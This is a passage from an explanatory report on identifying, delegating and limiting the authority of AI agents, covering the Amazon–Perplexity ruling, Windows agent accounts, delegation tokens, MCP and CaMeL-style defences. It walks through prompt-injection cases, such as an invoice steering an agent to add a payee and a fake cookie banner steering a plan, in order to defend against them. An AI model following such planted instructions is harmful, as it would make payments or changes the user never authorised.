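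The court also applied the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law against liability. Amazon's theory could have made ordinary customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access, and the judges doubted that Congress intended that. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly.

The judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. Amazon had argued that shopping through the Assistant was a worse experience, but the court thought customers who chose the Assistant would blame it rather than Amazon.

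Amazon had a reasonable point about control, because Perplexity's servers determine the clicks when a customer asks for detergent. But the ruling gives more weight to which computer sent the requests. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the case alongside McCarthy, thinks the opinion leaves undefined how involved a developer must be to become the legally responsible actor.

The court ruled only on access under these laws, on the evidence so far, and said it was not creating a general legal regime for AI agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, and whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself be the one accessing a website. ZwillGen points out that the court also did not need to decide whether the access was authorized or whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires.

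A footnote preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service, which may leave customers exposed to liability. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* argues that failing to identify an agent is a contractual matter, and that any breach is by the customers, because Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to its users.

### After the ruling

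Konnath's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. Because the August ruling rested on how Comet's parts communicate, an error in describing that communication could matter a great deal.

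The evening before, Amazon had also begun to block Meta's assistant, Muse, with a notice that unauthorized agents violate the terms Amazon's customers agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss the amended suit. At a hearing on 20 November, she indicated that a claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December she had dismissed part of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). Amazon may now try to prove those claims, which the ruling did not decide.

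### Access and causation

The Ninth Circuit decided who accessed Amazon's computers without having to decide who caused any particular purchase. Under the court's reasoning, Dana would probably be the person who accessed the accounting site in all four payee histories, so the firm can't use the ruling to choose among them.

The ruling therefore doesn't prove that a user performed everything her agent did. She can intentionally access a site to read invoices without intending to add a payee. A trace proving that an invoice steered the agent also doesn't mean that Perplexity, or any other developer, accessed the site. The California law also covers a person who knowingly and without permission causes a computer to be accessed, which may describe the invoice's writer better than it described Perplexity.

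The ruling applies less easily to a cloud browser, because the provider's computer does contact the website. Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid direct connections between their systems and the sites their agents use. Developers who follow that advice will run agents in the user's browser, where Fayolle and colleagues found that an agent's connection looked the same as a person's. This arrangement best protects a developer under the CFAA, but it also gives a website the least chance of telling Dana from her agent.

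## Giving the agent its own account and credentials

As long as Dana and her agent use the same account, no one can tell from its activity log which of them took an action. The obvious remedy is to give the agent its own account, and Microsoft has started by giving agents a separate account on the user's computer.

### A second user in Windows

An operating system separates people who share a machine by giving each person an account. It uses the account to decide which files that person's programs may open, and records the programs' activity under it. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes extending this arrangement to agents, beginning with Copilot Actions, which clicks and types in Windows programs. Copilot Actions runs under its own standard account, and the user shares files with it as she might with another person.

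The agent works in an agent workspace, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, so Dana can keep using hers. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) states the aim that an agent's actions be "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user". It also calls for a tamper-evident log of agents' activity, but as a principle rather than a feature people could use. One odd effect of the separation was that Windows could warn Dana that someone else was still using her PC if she tried to shut it down while Copilot Actions was active.

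A separate account doesn't necessarily keep an agent away from private files. In the December 2025 preview, an agent could request access to six common folders, including Documents and Downloads, and Dana could grant it permanently. Her contracts and invoices are probably in those folders.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) set out a broader plan and introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a toolkit that lets developers limit what an agent can access. One option, process isolation, restricts a program that runs in the user's environment. The other, session isolation, gives the agent a separate desktop, clipboard, set of input devices and user account. Windows attributes everything in that session to the agent's identity, which can be local to the computer or come from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. The first release was to support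 only non-interactive sessions, which no person operates.

Both options were in early preview by July, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026). Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October, as IlSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox* reports. By then session containers had their own account, desktop and clipboard, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*. Clubic adds that Windows could report blocked operations only for process containers, which are less suitable for an agent that needs a desktop.

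The most important feature for attribution, using Entra to help distinguish an agent's activity from its user's, wasn't ready. Microsoft promised in its October announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, that Windows would support this "soon". Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026) also lists these identity controls among the parts left for later.

| Date | Available | Still in preview or to come |
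|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Nothing for general use | Agent accounts and workspaces, which testers had to switch on |
| July 2026 | Nothing for general use | Process and session isolation, in early preview |
| October 2026 | MXC, including session containers with their own accounts | Entra's separation of agent and user activity on the device |
| November 2026 | MXC | Company-wide control of local agents, in preview |

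Later in October, Microsoft was extending its agent identities to programs on users' own machines, including agents that its security sensors discover, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026). *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), the source for the last row of the table, reports that companies could block devices with unapproved agents, but that this feature was only in preview. By mid-November, organisations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, Microsoft's management service, according to Microsoft (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many worked under separate accounts.

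Microsoft also supports a less disruptive arrangement, described in *Build and run agents locally on Windows*, in which a coding agent stays in the user's session and Windows can tag its processes for attribution. This suits an agent that starts its own programs, but it would help much less with an extension in Dana's Chrome, because she and the extension act through the same browser.

### Signing in to a website as Dana

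Suppose Dana's agent now has its own Windows account and its own browser. That browser has none of her cookies, so the accounting site requires a sign-in. Dana enters her password there, and the site sets a cookie for the account "dana". When the agent then adds a payee, Windows can record that the agent's account ran the browser, but the accounting site still logs "dana added a payee".

The separate browser is still worth having because Dana and the agent each sign in, which gives them different cookies for her account. If the site logs which login session made each change, and the firm has noted which session was the agent's, the firm can separate their actions without any new technology. It could also compare the site's log with Windows' record of when the agent's browser was running. This method fails if Dana takes over inside the agent's workspace, which Microsoft's design allows. The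 separate browser also doesn't protect against the booby-trapped invoice, since the agent's cookie carries all of Dana's permissions.

The firm could go further and create an account called "dana-agent" on the accounting site. The log would then name the agent, and the site could let it read invoices but not add payees. However, somebody has to create such an account on every site the agent uses, and perhaps pay for it. Many sites, such as a household bank's, don't offer a suitable kind of account. The firm also can't trace the log's entries to Dana unless it keeps a reliable list of whose agent it is. If Lee uses the agent too, even that list won't show who made the request.

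### Tokens that name both parties

OAuth, the system behind most "connect this app" screens, lets a service give a program a token to use instead of the user's password. The program sends the token with each request. A token can be limited to a set of permissions, called scopes, and usually expires.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a specification published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in January 2020, defines a way to trade one token for another. It distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent receives a token that makes it look exactly like Dana to the service. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token records that the agent is acting for her.

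For Dana's agent, a delegation could work like this:

1. The agent sends the firm's login service one token that represents Dana and another that represents itself. It asks for permission to read invoices on the accounting site.
2. The login service verifies both tokens and checks whether the agent may act for Dana.
3. It issues a new, signed token for the accounting site.
4. The agent sends this token with its request. The site verifies the signature and decides whether to allow the request.

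The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "firm-login",
  "aud": "accounting-site",
  "sub": "dana",
  "scope": "read_invoices",
  "exp": 1789726500,
  "act": { "sub": "dana-agent" }
}
```

The first two entries give the issuer and the intended recipient. "sub" is the subject, the person whose authority the token represents, and "act" is the actor, the party using the token. The token expires at 10:15 UTC on 18 September 2026, expressed in OAuth as seconds since the start of 1970. Without the "act" entry, this would be an impersonation token, and the site couldn't tell Dana from her agent.

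The site has to use that entry. If its log has space for only one name and its developers choose the subject, the log will show "dana" again.

Computer-use agents also face a practical obstacle, because programs normally send such tokens to an API, an interface designed for software, while an agent that clicks through web pages relies on a cookie. Many applications have no suitable API, which is one reason Microsoft now gives agents whole cloud computers, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*. For such an agent, the accounting site would have to accept the token at sign-in and create a browser session labelled with both the agent's name and Dana's. The site could then log every later click in that session as made by the agent on Dana's behalf.

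### Quoting Dana and acting for her

An agent can claim to represent someone without having any proof. Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin (1993), in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, give a precise way to describe the difference. Their logic treats a request as a statement that some principal "says". If an agent reports a request from Dana, they write

Agent | Dana says *s*,

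and read the first part as "agent quoting Dana". It means only that the agent says that Dana says *s*. For an agent with proof of delegation they use a stronger expression:

Agent for Dana = (Agent | Dana) ∧ (Server | Dana).

The symbol ∧ means that both must make the statement. The server is a delegation server, which repeats the agent's claim only if Dana has appointed that agent to act for her. This server doesn't have to exist, because a signed certificate or token does the same job. In the token exchange above, the firm's login service issues the token.

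| What the agent sends | In the logic | What the service has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A request with Dana's cookie | Dana says *s* | That whoever holds the cookie is Dana |
| A request from a service account, with "requested by Dana" in a text field | Agent quoting Dana says *s* | The agent's word |
| A request with the delegation token | Agent for Dana says *s* | The login service's word that Dana appointed the agent |

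A service may reasonably accept the agent's quotation of its user when little is at stake. For example, the office wiki could show a page when the agent says Dana wants to read it, if everyone in the office may read that page anyway. But a quotation is poor grounds for adding a payee, because anything that can steer the agent can also make it quote Dana falsely.

A service can also put "Agent for Dana" on an access list as a principal separate from Dana. The accounting site could then give Dana both permissions and "Agent for Dana" only the right to read invoices. The firm couldn't apply this rule while every request arrived as "dana".

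But the delegation server confirms only that Dana appointed the agent. It will support anything the agent attributes to her, within the limits she set when she appointed it. An agent that mistakes an instruction in an invoice for Dana's wish can therefore produce a valid statement on her behalf.

### How a read-only limit disappears

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. A main agent might send bookkeeping to a finance sub-agent, which then calls a payment service. Surapani and colleagues describe how a limit on the first agent can disappear on the way. With Dana as the user, their example runs as follows:

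| Step | What the next program receives | Is the read-only limit still there? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana asks the main agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox | Her request, with permission to read | Yes |
| The main agent opens an email with a planted instruction to make a payment | The instruction, as ordinary text | Yes |
| The main agent passes the payment to the finance sub-agent | A request to pay | No |
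| The sub-agent calls the payment service | A valid credential that allows payments | No |

The payment service correctly authenticates its caller and makes the payment. It can't detect that Dana had allowed only reading, or that an email had suggested the payment. Each program acted sensibly on the information it received. The main agent's task included the read-only limit, but the agent didn't pass it on.

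Token exchange can carry the limits on the main agent's access over to a sub-agent. The sub-agent would trade the main agent's token for one that names Dana as the subject, the sub-agent as the current actor and the main agent as the previous actor. If the scope were still "read_invoices", the payment service would refuse a payment request. For the limits to hold, the sub-agent must have no payment credential of its own to fall back on. The login service must also refuse to issue a wider token than the one it received, which RFC 8693 leaves to the service's policy.

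The standard lets a token list earlier actors, but only for information. When a service decides whether to allow a request, it must consider only the token's main entries and the current actor. A payment service that follows the standard therefore couldn't refuse a payment merely because an agent that reads email had taken part earlier, although an investigator could use the list afterwards.

Another kind of token makes it impossible to remove a limit. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2014, use a chain of codes much like the one in a tamper-evident log. The service that creates a macaroon has a secret key *K* and computes the first code from it. Each new limit, *c*<sub>i</sub>, then changes the code:

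*s*<sub>0</sub> = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*<sub>i</sub> = HMAC(*s*<sub>i−1</sub>, *c*<sub>i</sub>)

HMAC is a function that combines a key with some text to produce a short code. Nobody can feasibly recover the key from the code. An agent receives the macaroon's limits and only the latest code. It can use that code to add "read only" before giving the macaroon to a sub-agent. The sub-agent can add further limits, but it can't remove "read only" because it would need the previous code.

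In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested a broker that combines these ideas. They assumed that an attacker controls everything the model writes. The broker stands between agents and their tools, issues a narrower token at each handover and checks every call without consulting a model. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform all 8,100 possible actions with a shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed isn't a serious objection.

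Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker they tested. One of their attacks succeeded, when the attacker could present the sub-agent's identity as well as its token. They had assumed this wouldn't happen. The average of 1.5 is also less reassuring than it looks, because those are the actions the task requires. If Dana's task is to add a payee, a hijacked agent could still add the wrong one.

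### Tokens that servers may not pass on

Agents often reach a service through an intermediary program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to these programs, which are called MCP servers. Suppose a small company runs an MCP server that lets agents work with Dana's accounting site. Her agent sends the server a token, and the server's easiest option is to forward the same token to the accounting site.

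MCP's authorization rules forbid this practice, known as token pass-through. An MCP server must accept only tokens intended for it, and when it calls another service it must use a separate token for that service. Otherwise the accounting site might attribute a request to Dana's agent when the MCP server had composed it. Anyone who stole the token from the server could also use it directly with the accounting site, bypassing the server's limits.

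The ban keeps a false name out of the log but doesn't ensure that the right names are recorded. If the server's separate token belonged to a service account that represents all its customers, the site would record only the company that runs the server. A delegation token could name Dana as well, but MCP doesn't require one. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 ties each token to a particular server but doesn't provide a way to narrow authority at each handover or record delegation between agents. They rated the protocol by reading its specification, and two of their tables are inconsistent about whether it partly covers revocation and audit, so their finer distinctions deserve less weight.

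MCP's security guidance also warns of a confused-deputy attack that relies on a browser session. Some MCP servers identify themselves to an outside service as the same app for every agent that connects. When Dana first approves that app, the service stores a cookie so that it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker then registers a program with the MCP server and sends Dana a link that starts a new connection. The outside service finds her cookie and skips the consent screen, and the MCP server sends the resulting login code to the attacker's program. The MCP server can prevent this by asking Dana to approve each new program before it contacts the service. Dana would have to answer herself, because Hossen's agents approved nearly every access request that a web page told them to approve.

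### Signing web requests

Tokens require the site and the token issuer to cooperate to some extent. A company needs a simpler way to identify its agents when they visit thousands of unfamiliar websites. RFC 9421, which the IETF published in February 2024, defines how a program can attach a digital signature to a web request. Web Bot Auth is a proposal for using these signatures to identify bots and agents. Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare did much of the early work on it.

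The agent's operator creates a pair of keys, publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret. The agent's browser uses the secret key to sign certain parts of each request and adds a header with the operator's domain. The site receiving the request fetches the published key and checks the signature. Unlike a User-Agent string, which is easy to fake, this signature can't be produced without the secret key.

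Under the Web Bot Auth proposal, the signature can cover as little as the receiving site's name, the operator's header and a short validity period. Such a signature proves that somebody with the operator's key signed a visit to the accounting site at about that time, but it doesn't cover the bank account number in the payee form. RFC 9421 lets the signer include the page's address and a hash of the form's contents, which would make the signature much better evidence about a particular payment.

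The site gets Dana's name from the cookie, not the signature, so it could record "an OpenAI browser in Dana's session". For an agent that clicks through pages, this may be the easiest way to log both names. In the 1993 logic, it falls between quoting and delegation, because the cookie suggests that Dana gave the agent access but nothing confirms it.

Operators of hosted browsers have been the main early users of request signing. ChatGPT's agent signed its requests when Fayolle and colleagues tested it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered signing in the hosted browser it sells to developers, and Visa has built on Web Bot Auth in a scheme that helps shops recognise shopping agents. Signing is harder for agents that run in a user's own browser. If the extension's secret key is on Dana's laptop, she or a malicious program might extract it. If the operator keeps the key on its servers, it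 has to sign each request remotely and learns more about which sites she visits.

### What is a standard and what is a draft

Companies often describe their agent products as following open standards, but the documents behind that claim have very different standing.

| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| RFC 8693 | Exchanging tokens, with an optional record of the actor | Published on the IETF's standards track, January 2020 |
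| RFC 9421 | Signing web requests | Published on the IETF's standards track, February 2024 |
| MCP authorization | Tokens for MCP servers | Published protocol from outside the IETF, revised 28 July 2026 |
| Transaction Tokens | Carrying the user and details of the original request through several services | Draft of an IETF working group in early 2026 |
| Web Bot Auth | Identifying the operator of a bot or agent | Draft in early 2026, with an IETF working group since 2025 |
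| AI Agent Authentication and Authorization | Applying existing identity standards to agents | Internet-Draft in 2026 |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Proposing a practical demonstration project | Published February 2026, with comments open until 2 April |

An Internet-Draft is a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless renewed. The draft on agent authentication treats an agent as a running program with delegated authority. According to Surapani and colleagues, it stresses that information about the user must be preserved along the chain so that services can use it for authorization and audit.

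NIST, the US government's standards institute, asked in a concept paper how organisations could apply existing methods such as OAuth to identify agents, authorise them and record what they do. The paper did not propose a standard. NIST also began a wider initiative on agent standards that month.

Most of the parts therefore exist, but no finished standard combines them. As of August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi found no standard profile for giving each successive agent a short-lived token that is tied to that agent, carries narrower permissions than the last, and is enforced outside the model. Surapani and colleagues point out another problem, between organisations. The firm may know exactly what "Dana's bookkeeping agent" is allowed to do, but the bank has no agreed way to interpret that description or to learn that the firm has withdrawn it.

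### The argument over agents identifying themselves

None of this helps if an agent doesn't identify itself as an agent. A label lets a site set separate rules for agents and makes the site's log more accurate, which protects Dana if the agent makes a mistake. It would also spare some human users false alarms from behavioural detection.

The main objection is that a site can use the label to block the agent. Amazon wanted Perplexity to label its agent for that purpose, and Manus, the only agent that Cloudflare fully blocked in Wang and colleagues' test, had probably identified itself. If labelling gets agents blocked, developers will learn to avoid it, and sites will be left with unlabelled agents.

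A second objection is that a site may not be entitled to know that a user is working through an agent. People have always used software to help them read and fill in web pages, and they don't normally have to tell the site. A screen reader that identified itself on every page would reveal that its user probably has poor eyesight. A full delegation chain could likewise show a supplier how Dana's firm organises its work. Surapani and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems of sending identity information between organisations.

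Defenders of identification can answer that secrecy is unreliable protection. Sites can already recognise a hosted browser by its network address and fingerprint, so its operator gains little by leaving out the signature. This reply is weaker for an extension in the user's own browser, which is much harder to recognise.

A better answer is to combine the duty to identify an agent with a right of access. European banking offers a precedent. Financial apps used to sign in to customers' accounts with the customers' own passwords, and banks had difficulty telling the apps from the customers. The EU's second Payment Services Directive and the rules under it required apps to identify themselves to the bank, and banks to give licensed apps access when the customer agreed. Banks could no longer exclude an app just because they had learned it belonged to a competitor. This arrangement required a licensing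 system, which would be excessive for an agent that compares the prices of garden chairs.

Agents could also be required to identify themselves only for actions that would do real harm if attributed to the wrong party. Dana's agent might browse a shop without identifying itself but sign the request that places an order or adds a payee. Alternatively, a cryptographic credential could prove that an accountable company operates the agent without revealing which one. A site could then still block all agents, but it couldn't block only those run by a competitor.

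The risk that a site will exclude agents that identify themselves depends on how the site makes money. Dana's firm pays for its accounting site, so the site has little to gain from driving away the firm's agent and much to gain from an accurate log. It already makes sense for agents to identify themselves there. A shop that sells advertising has a motive to keep agents out, so asking agents to identify themselves to it without any protection against exclusion mostly helps the shop.

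### A valid chain and an unwanted payee

Suppose everything works. Dana's agent has its own Windows account, the accounting site accepts delegation tokens, and its log has room for both names. The four histories of the payee would then produce these entries:

| What happened | Entry in the log |
|---|---|
| Dana clicked | dana added a payee |
| Dana told the agent | dana-agent, for dana, added a payee |
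| An invoice steered the agent | dana-agent, for dana, added a payee |
| Lee told the agent | dana-agent, for lee, added a payee, or a refusal if Lee may not add payees |

This is much better than four identical lines. The fourth line depends on the program around the agent, which has to use a token for Lee when it carries out Lee's request. If it uses Dana's because her session is open, the fourth line will be the same as the second and third.

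Those two lines are the same in any case. With invented figures, suppose the firm's accountant at first gives Dana's click a probability of 60%, her instruction 30%, a planted instruction 6% and Lee's request 4%. An entry that names the agent acting for Dana rules out the first and last histories, if the system works as described. The remaining two have to share the probability:

Dana's instruction: 30 / (30 + 6) ≈ 83%

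Planted instruction: 6 / (30 + 6) ≈ 17%

The planted instruction is now more likely, but only because two other explanations have been ruled out. Dana's instruction is still five times as likely as the planted one, because the chain would look the same in either case. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that a valid token shows that a request came from a known program, but not that the operation fits the current task or has the right recipient.

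The names in the entries are only as reliable as the separation between the two accounts. If the agent can get at Dana's ordinary cookie, it can act under her name, so an entry marked "dana" doesn't prove that a person clicked. If Dana can get at the agent's key, she can add an accomplice's account and make the entry look like the agent's. Running the agent in its own Windows session helps with the first problem. Solving the second requires keeping the key where Dana can't use it, such as on the provider's servers, but then she has to trust the provider's records instead of her own.

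In the 1993 logic, the request in the third history came from the agent quoting the invoice, but it arrived as the agent acting for Dana because the program attached her token to whatever the model decided to do. The login service could have prevented this by confirming only a payee Dana had chosen and tying the permission to that one action. It would have needed to get the supplier's name and bank account number from Dana through a channel that the invoice couldn't affect.

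## Limiting authority to the task and confirming actions

A delegation token can limit the agent to a scope such as "add payees", but that scope still lets it add any payee. A task-bound permission allows only one stated action on one stated object, with a limit and an expiry time.

### Two permissions for Dana

Suppose Dana asks the agent to summarise September's invoices, and the accounting site gives the agent only the first permission below. The summary includes a $1,840 bill from a new supplier, Harlow Print. Dana phones the supplier for its bank account number, then grants the second permission on a screen that the agent doesn't control.

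| | To read invoices | To pay Harlow Print |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Read | Add one payee and pay it once |
| Object | Invoices dated September 2026 | Harlow Print, account ending 5120 |
| Limit | No changes | $1,840 |
| Expiry | End of the day | 30 minutes after Dana's approval |

The first permission doesn't let the agent add a payee. If an invoice leads the agent to try, the site blocks the attempt, even though Dana's own account is allowed to add payees.

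Suppose the agent has the second permission and opens a web page with Harlow Print's contact details. An attacker has put a different account number there, ending in 8836, and the agent copies it into the form. The site compares the form with the permission. The action, name and amount match, but the account number doesn't, so the site refuses the payment. Hossen's check at the service prevented a similar error.

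The site has to compare the full account number, since an attacker might find an account with the same last four digits. It also has to cancel the permission after one payment, or an agent under an attacker's influence could send $1,840 repeatedly. The agent must have no access to Dana's ordinary cookie, because that would let it act outside the permission's limits.

This comparison catches a change made after Dana's approval. If she copied the false number from the invoice itself, the permission would name the attacker's account and every field would match. She would lose at most $1,840, which is much better than giving the agent an open-ended right to pay people, but the fraud would succeed. Her phone call protects her from that kind of fraud.

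*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can also do more than the user wanted while staying within its permissions. Dana's reading permission would let the agent open every September invoice when she had asked about only one.

### Tracking where data came from

Dana supplied the account number herself because a number in an invoice might belong to an attacker. An agent program could apply the same caution automatically if it recorded where each value came from. Rajani and colleagues use labels to track where values come from in ordinary programs. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this for agents by having one model read the user's request and another read untrusted material.

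Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the mechanism. If Dana asked such an agent to pay Harlow Print's latest invoice, it would work roughly like this:

1. A privileged model reads her request, but no invoices, and writes a short program. The program finds the invoice, gets the amount and account number from it, and calls a payment tool.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program.
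3. When the program needs something from the invoice, the interpreter asks a quarantined model to read it. This model has no tools and can only return values.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy and allows or refuses the call.

A sentence hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program without reading the invoice. It can still make the quarantined model return a false account number, and the labels are there to catch that. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules fits Dana's case:

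always (call *send_money* ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

This rule forbids the agent from sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. Their extension of CaMeL checks such rules against the whole program before any tool runs, so the agent doesn't waste work on a program that ends in a forbidden payment.

The rule would block the attacker's account number, but it would also block the genuine account number and amount, since both come from the invoice. Dana would have to confirm them. For an existing supplier, the program could instead take the account number from a record she had already checked.

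### What CaMeL costs

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in areas such as email, banking and travel, where some of the material contains planted instructions. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policies switched on. With them off, injections succeeded in 138 of 141 trials in one category with one model, so separating the two models isn't enough without the labels.

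Sources agree less about how much useful work the agent still does. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an unprotected agent's. But in the *SecureClaw* rerun, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks when not under attack, while the paper's own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports a collapse in completed tasks.

Both later papers promote a competing design, and *SecureClaw* used an adapted version of CaMeL's software. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes another reason results may vary. The privileged model writes its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs to know the output's format in advance, but AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out. The loss is probably real, but its size depends partly on how well the tools are documented.

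CaMeL also has a gap that matters for bookkeeping, since paying bills from documents is a large part of Dana's job. If a user asks the agent to pay the bill in a document that an attacker wrote, the payment follows the user's instruction, so CaMeL doesn't block it. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, one of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind, and CaMeL's designers treat it as outside the threats they meant to stop.

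### A plan written before seeing the screen

Unlike a payment tool, a click at a point on the screen has no obvious purpose and no separate fields for the recipient and the amount. It might save a payee or close a window. A computer-use agent also normally looks at the screen before each step, which CaMeL's privileged model isn't allowed to do.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gets around the second problem by having the privileged model write a plan with a branch for every situation it expects. While the plan runs, a quarantined model describes the screen and finds buttons. Another model answers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cookie banner is visible, and the interpreter uses the answers to choose the branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Roughly half of each plan never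 ran because it covered situations that didn't arise.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, the protected agent completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 in at least one of five attempts, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen. The 109 appear to be the tasks that Claude had completed without protection, so even with five attempts, protection would mean losing 43% of them. Allowing five attempts is also generous, because an agent that has paid the wrong supplier can't just start again. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

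Instructions on the screen can't add a step to the plan, but false screen content can still affect which branch the interpreter chooses. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan has a legitimate step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Checking the screenshot against the page's code stopped the attack for only some advertisements, and a second model couldn't reliably distinguish false banners from real ones.

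They left out CaMeL's policies on data, partly because such rules need actions with a fixed meaning, so their agent couldn't enforce the rule about tainted payees. For payments, it would be simpler for the accounting site to offer agents a payment tool, and for agents to click through the site only for work where a mistake does less harm.

### Authority that descends from the request

CaMeL tracks data. In *Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026), the system tracks authority instead. Each chain of actions begins with a request, and the person making it selects some of her permissions for it. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is the set of permissions available at step *i*, then

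*C*<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ *C*<sub>i</sub>.

Every step has the same permissions as the one before it, or fewer, so no step can use a permission that the original request didn't carry. In set notation, *C*<sub>n</sub> ⊆ *C*<sub>0</sub>, where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the set of permissions in the original request and *C*<sub>n</sub> is the set at the last step, *n*. Each step must also come with evidence that the previous step caused it.

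This would stop the booby-trapped invoice, because Dana's request for a summary carries only *C*<sub>0</sub> = {read September's invoices}. Even if the agent holds her wider authority for other work, it can't use it in this chain. Likewise, if Lee isn't allowed to add payees, a chain that starts with Lee can't gain that right from Dana's open session.

Gallo proves that a confused deputy can't occur in a valid chain. A second proof shows why ordinary checks fail. If an agent holds authority that a request lacks, a service that checks only the agent's authority can't distinguish proper use of it from use caused by the wrong request. Any system that can distinguish them must account for the chain in some form, even if only through a one-time code.

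Both proofs are about a model, and they rest on the strong assumptions that nobody can forge the evidence linking the steps and that the program checking the chain works correctly. Gallo leaves how to construct that evidence to separate work and considers only single chains that don't split or merge.

A bigger difficulty is that programs may also start their own chains, as Hardy's compiler did when it wrote its statistics. A steered agent might present adding a new payee as its own housekeeping, and Gallo acknowledges that the model doesn't specify when a program may start a chain. The result also depends on *C*<sub>0</sub> being narrow. If Dana's request included a general right to add payees, adding the attacker's account would be a valid continuation.

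### What a confirmation proves

The site needs evidence that Dana granted the permission to pay Harlow Print. A passkey, which is a secret key stored on a phone, laptop or small security device, can provide some. After the user touches the device or passes a fingerprint or PIN check, the device uses the key to sign a random challenge from the site. An agent can't touch the sensor, although it can click the button that requests a touch.

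W3C's *Web Authentication*, the standard for passkeys, allows a passkey to be used only on the site it belongs to. This protects against imitation sites, but not against an agent that an attacker has steered, because the agent is working on the real site.

A touch shows that someone was present, and a fingerprint makes it likely that it was Dana, but neither shows what she was agreeing to. MDN's *Using Secure Payment Confirmation*, a guide for web developers, warns that the passkey standard alone provides no evidence of consent to a payment. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a slide deck from a Swiss security firm, adds that someone could misuse a login confirmation for a payment, or a payment confirmation for a login. For example, Dana might approve a payment by touching the sensor because she thinks the site has logged her out.

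A transaction signature also covers the details of the payment. With Secure Payment Confirmation, a proposed web standard, the browser displays the merchant's name, the card or account to charge, the amount and the currency. When Dana approves, her device signs what the browser displayed, and the bank can verify the signature. If an agent or a web page later changes the amount, the signature no longer matches. European payment rules similarly require a code tied to the amount and payee, according to *Dynamic Linking with Passkeys* (Delitz, 2024).

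The details MDN lists don't include the payee's bank account number. If an attacker changed Northgate Timber's account number but not its name, the screen would look right and Dana would sign. An accounting site would need to display and sign the full number, preferably on her phone, because an agent that controls her desktop might be able to cover or alter what she sees on it.

*WebAuthn and SPC*, published by EMVCo, the card industry's standards body, describes such a signature as evidence that the cardholder accepted the terms. The signature is good evidence that the terms were on the screen when she approved. It would also settle part of the payee dispute, since the agent couldn't have produced it alone. But no signature can show that she read the terms or understood whose account it was.

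### How carefully people approve

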